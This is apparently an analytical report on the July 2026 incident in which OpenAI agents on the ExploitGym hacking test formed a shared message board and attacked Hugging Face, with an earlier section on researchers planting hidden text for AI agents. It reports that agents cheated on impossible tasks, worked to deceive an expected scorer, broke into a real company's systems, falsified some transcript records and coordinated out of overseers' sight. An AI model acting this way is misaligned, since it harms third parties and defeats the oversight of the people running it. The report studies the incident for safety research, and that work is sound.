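Swarmchasers contacted the Amap agents while they were still running. After publishing its preliminary report on 4 October, the group noticed an agent using the word "fleet", according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*. "Fleet" is a common word, so this was only a hint that agents had read the report. The researchers added text to the report's page, hidden from human readers, that invited agents to write to an inbox for help and asked about their model, task and operator.

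Messages began to arrive on 7 October. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that one agent explained its task but declined to give further details of its system, citing security. After receiving help with six location labels, it thanked the researchers and confirmed that the labels matched what it had found independently. This is good evidence that at least one agent could find information outside its task, act on it and hold a conversation. A fixed script would be very unlikely to check the labels against its own results.

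The conversation doesn't show that the agents were in contact. Each could have found the page separately while searching for information about Amap. The experiment also made later evidence harder to interpret, because agents that had read the same page might use the same words or try the same methods without being in contact. If agents had been able to see each other's messages in the inbox, the page could also have become a means of contact.

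A variation on the hidden text could test directly whether agents are in contact. The researchers could show each visitor a different code of eight random letters, of which there are about 209 billion, and describe it as useful for getting help. If an agent later used a code shown to another visitor, it could not realistically have guessed it. The researchers would still have to rule out one agent visiting twice from different addresses, or a web service giving one visitor a stored copy of the page made for another. If the codes never spread, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agents might be in contact but have no reason to share the codes.

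## What internal records showed in the Hugging Face incident

The people who studied the German wiki and the urlquery scans had only public traces. In July 2026, in another incident involving OpenAI's agents, outside investigators could also read the agents' messages and written reasoning. We can therefore compare what the victim inferred from its logs with records that outsiders rarely see.

### What the victim could infer

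Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the attack from start to finish. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* adds that the company had not determined which language model was used, or whether it was one anyone can download and run.

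OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source of the attack. It made this public on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company found out. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked. The agents had been leaving messages on OpenAI's systems for days, but the company had not yet connected the messages with the attack.

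Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction of the attack on 27 July. As quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from 9 to 13 July. It combined its own logs with those of an outside computing environment that the attacker had used. The reconstruction's opening, reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent" running on several OpenAI models. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) also describes a single attacker, "an OpenAI model". The internal records later showed that about 700 agents had taken part.

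The reference to a single agent may have been only a manner of speaking, but one fast agent could have kept up the pace of the attack. The recovered actions average one every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, and even on the busiest day, 11 July, the 7,677 actions average one every 11 seconds.

On 12 July the count fell by half, to 3,892. According to the internal records, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, about 01:30 that morning, probably because something had shut them down. The fall in activity was therefore poor evidence about their goal, though an outsider might have taken it to mean that the attacker had found what it wanted or had given up.

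### Six days with the records

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 26 August 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board the agents had used.

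OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant them to work separately. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

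Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, though, and expected a scorer to check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flags. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Instead, hundreds of agents worked for days on ways to deceive the scorer they expected. An observer who knew the agents' goal and the real scoring rules, but not their false belief about the scorer, would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

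### Why they attacked

The investigators concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. These agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs, or perhaps the scorer's code, on Hugging Face. The first public account had listed the datasets and credentials that the intruder had reached, which suggested an ordinary data theft. Once people knew that the agents were taking a test, stealing the answers seemed the obvious motive.

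An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason the agent gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
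| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same system labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other runs as the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want the record of another run to learn how it had been scored. Still, nearly every agent had a reason connected with its own test, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment.

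Hugging Face could hardly have inferred this motive from its logs, because an agent looking for answers would search many of the same places as one looking for the scorer's code.

### Conventions and coordinators

Agents began their messages with "zz" to put them at the top of the board, because the tool they used to read it listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. They marked messages as questions, answers or results, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

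The history of the board's mailboxes shows how internal records can distinguish an idea that spread between agents from one they reached separately because of a shared cause. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but none ever did. About five hours later, a second agent found too many entries on the board and came up with the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, another agent inspected a newly created inbox, wrote that it would adopt the new convention, and set up its own. The agents' reasoning suggests that they invented the mailbox at least twice before one clearly copied it, whereas someone who had only the dates would probably conclude that the idea had spread from the first mailbox.

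The agent that started the main board, PHASEONE10841, had posted a request for help with its impossible task. When replies began to arrive, it wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think it didn't realise how much its own message had inspired the others.

About ten hours later, a new agent, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Other agents, not PHASEONE[big], coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into "lanes" in which members specialised.

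Agents could also take over from one another. In one team, agent B was responsible for a shared file, which disappeared while B was not responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated because only B was supposed to write to that location. D looked up how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and left the file alone. We would expect this kind of substitution from a collective agent, but also from a well-organised swarm.

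The coordination often failed. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. PHASEONE[big] complained about duplicated work.

### Costs to the members

Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the others. For example, an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scoring worked. Several agents therefore left behind small programs to report this to the board. A fault in such a program could make the agent fail, and the agent would gain nothing if the program worked. The investigators think this let the group reach some results that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone.

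The project continued after the agents that began it were gone. Work on it faded after the first attempts on 9 July, until PHASEONE[big] assigned new agents to run it and told them to recruit volunteers. Early on 11 July, one volunteer's program finally reported the first part of the command that started the scorer.

These sacrifices are stronger evidence of a group goal if the volunteers had more to lose. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing its test, and that a fatal experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, the experiment would lose 0.05 passes for the agent and add three for the others. The agent would accept if it served the group but refuse if it cared only about its own test. If it is certain to fail anyway, it loses nothing by accepting, so its choice is much weaker evidence.

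Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by letting the flag appear in their transcripts. Sacrifices were therefore most common among agents that had little to lose, or thought they did, and those cases are the weakest evidence. One agent that others persuaded to end its run still had a very large budget, which makes its case harder to dismiss, but it too reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

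Other agents put their own tests first. The one that had proposed the reporting programs deleted its own program minutes before submitting because it thought the risk of failure was too high. Another wrote "We should obey collective" when it agreed to an experiment, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its promise. It decided to do so, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

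Very few agents declined to join the attack. Of the 533 already established on the board, more than 90% took part. One agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, and another continued but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

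The 90% figure describes agents that had already chosen to spend hours on the board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never appear in the board's records, so we can't treat the figure as the share of all agents that would have joined if invited.

### How far to trust the records

The investigators tested whether their records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and searching for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages, and identified the likely agent for six more. They estimate that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Each name on the board usually belonged to a single agent, which nobody could have established for the names on the German wiki.

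A partial record misled them on their earlier visits. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in some large collective plan. They learned that it was an agent's name only on the third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the record show a command or result that differed from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but successful large-scale falsification would, by design, be hard to detect.

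Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so AI systems did most of the reading. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis that people could only spot-check. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. This is a serious problem because exaggerated coordination would make the group look like more than a collection of individuals.

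OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published thoughts are paraphrases. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

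Even an accurate transcript may not reveal why an agent acted. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, treats the written reasoning as a record of the reasons agents gave, which may differ from the computation that caused their behaviour. Evidence of contact between agents is less affected by this problem. If an agent copies a file that only another agent could have supplied, the copy is evidence of contact, whatever the agent wrote about its motives. Claims that agents were loyal to the group depend much more on what the agents wrote.

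### What kind of group it was

Press accounts soon described the agents as a single being. Grinbaum, a philosopher at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, notes that Reuters wrote of a "swarm", The Decoder of an "organized collective" and Gizmodo of a "hierarchical quasi-government" with a hive mind. He thinks the reporters noticed a real structure but simplified it into a story with a protagonist. He compares this with the ancient Book of the Watchers, in which two hundred angels become a group by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The agents swore no such oath, and PHASEONE10841's first message, which a storyteller might choose as the founding moment, was only a request for help. A smaller board already existed by then.

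His own interpretation is that the agents' interactions produced a social entity, which he calls the Board, with "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". He gives four reasons:

- Nobody designed it.
- Its projects and conventions survived the departure of members.
- It was one group with different roles inside it.
- Agents treated its requests and rules as reasons to act.

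The last point matters most to his argument. The agents created the conventions by using them, and agents that arrived later encountered them as constraints. Grinbaum does not claim that the Board was conscious or morally responsible. He accepts that it had no clear boundary and no unified way of making decisions, so he does not call it an agent in List and Pettit's sense.

Grinbaum makes a good case that these agents' original tasks alone cannot explain what they did. But Rupert's objection to group minds still applies if we also consider the messages each agent received. An agent may obey a HOLD simply because it has read the HOLD and expects trouble for ignoring it. Grinbaum himself compares the Board to queues and markets, which also constrain the people who create them without needing goals of their own.

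A less dramatic reading is that the Board was many copies of a capable model, each trying to pass its assigned test, in a situation where sharing information helped nearly all of them. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model. They could understand very terse messages from unfamiliar agents, perhaps because they had the same training and similar tasks. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents in the incident accepted assignments so readily.

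An accidental perturbation test supports this reading. Agents had been using an earlier message board in June. On 6 July, while dealing with a security problem, OpenAI replaced the service that held it and, by its own account, erased every message. New runs began on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours agents had set up another board. About five hours later, PHASEONE10841 started the main board without knowing about that one. No group memory could have survived in the erased messages, so the model and its circumstances were evidently enough to produce a board again. The Board did have what Grinbaum calls persistence within those few days, but that doesn't explain why boards kept appearing.

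The deflationary reading is harder to apply to the agents that gave up a real chance of passing to help others. Training to collaborate might explain their behavior, but it would also mean they were no longer pursuing only their assigned tests. The copies also exchanged files, divided up work and changed their plans in response to one another, so they were clearly not a fleet.

Treating the whole group as one agent, as the definition by Jørgensen and colleagues requires, would correctly predict the rush towards Hugging Face once an agent had found a way in. The agents' separate motives predict it equally well, since 97 of the 100 agents in the sample wanted information about the scorer for reasons connected with their own tests. The single-agent description fits the details less well, because one agent in control of every run would not need to recruit volunteers, plead with them to keep promises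 or overwrite its own files.

The shutdown on 12 July removed all eleven agents that the investigators' AI system had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack, but it also stopped so many ordinary members that we cannot isolate the effect of losing the coordinators. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. By 13 July a new coordinator had emerged, and much of the remaining effort had moved to OpenAI's own systems. The group may have replaced its leaders and changed its methods, or the surviving agents may have turned to whatever still seemed useful.

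An experimenter could separate the explanations better by adding agents with solvable tasks, since those agents would have nothing to gain from research into cheating. If they ignored the board, self-interest would explain most of the cooperation. If they took over abandoned projects and failed their own tests as a result, the group's influence would be much harder to dismiss. The experimenter would then need to repeat the test with a model not trained to collaborate. Wijk and colleagues could not run even the first version on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.
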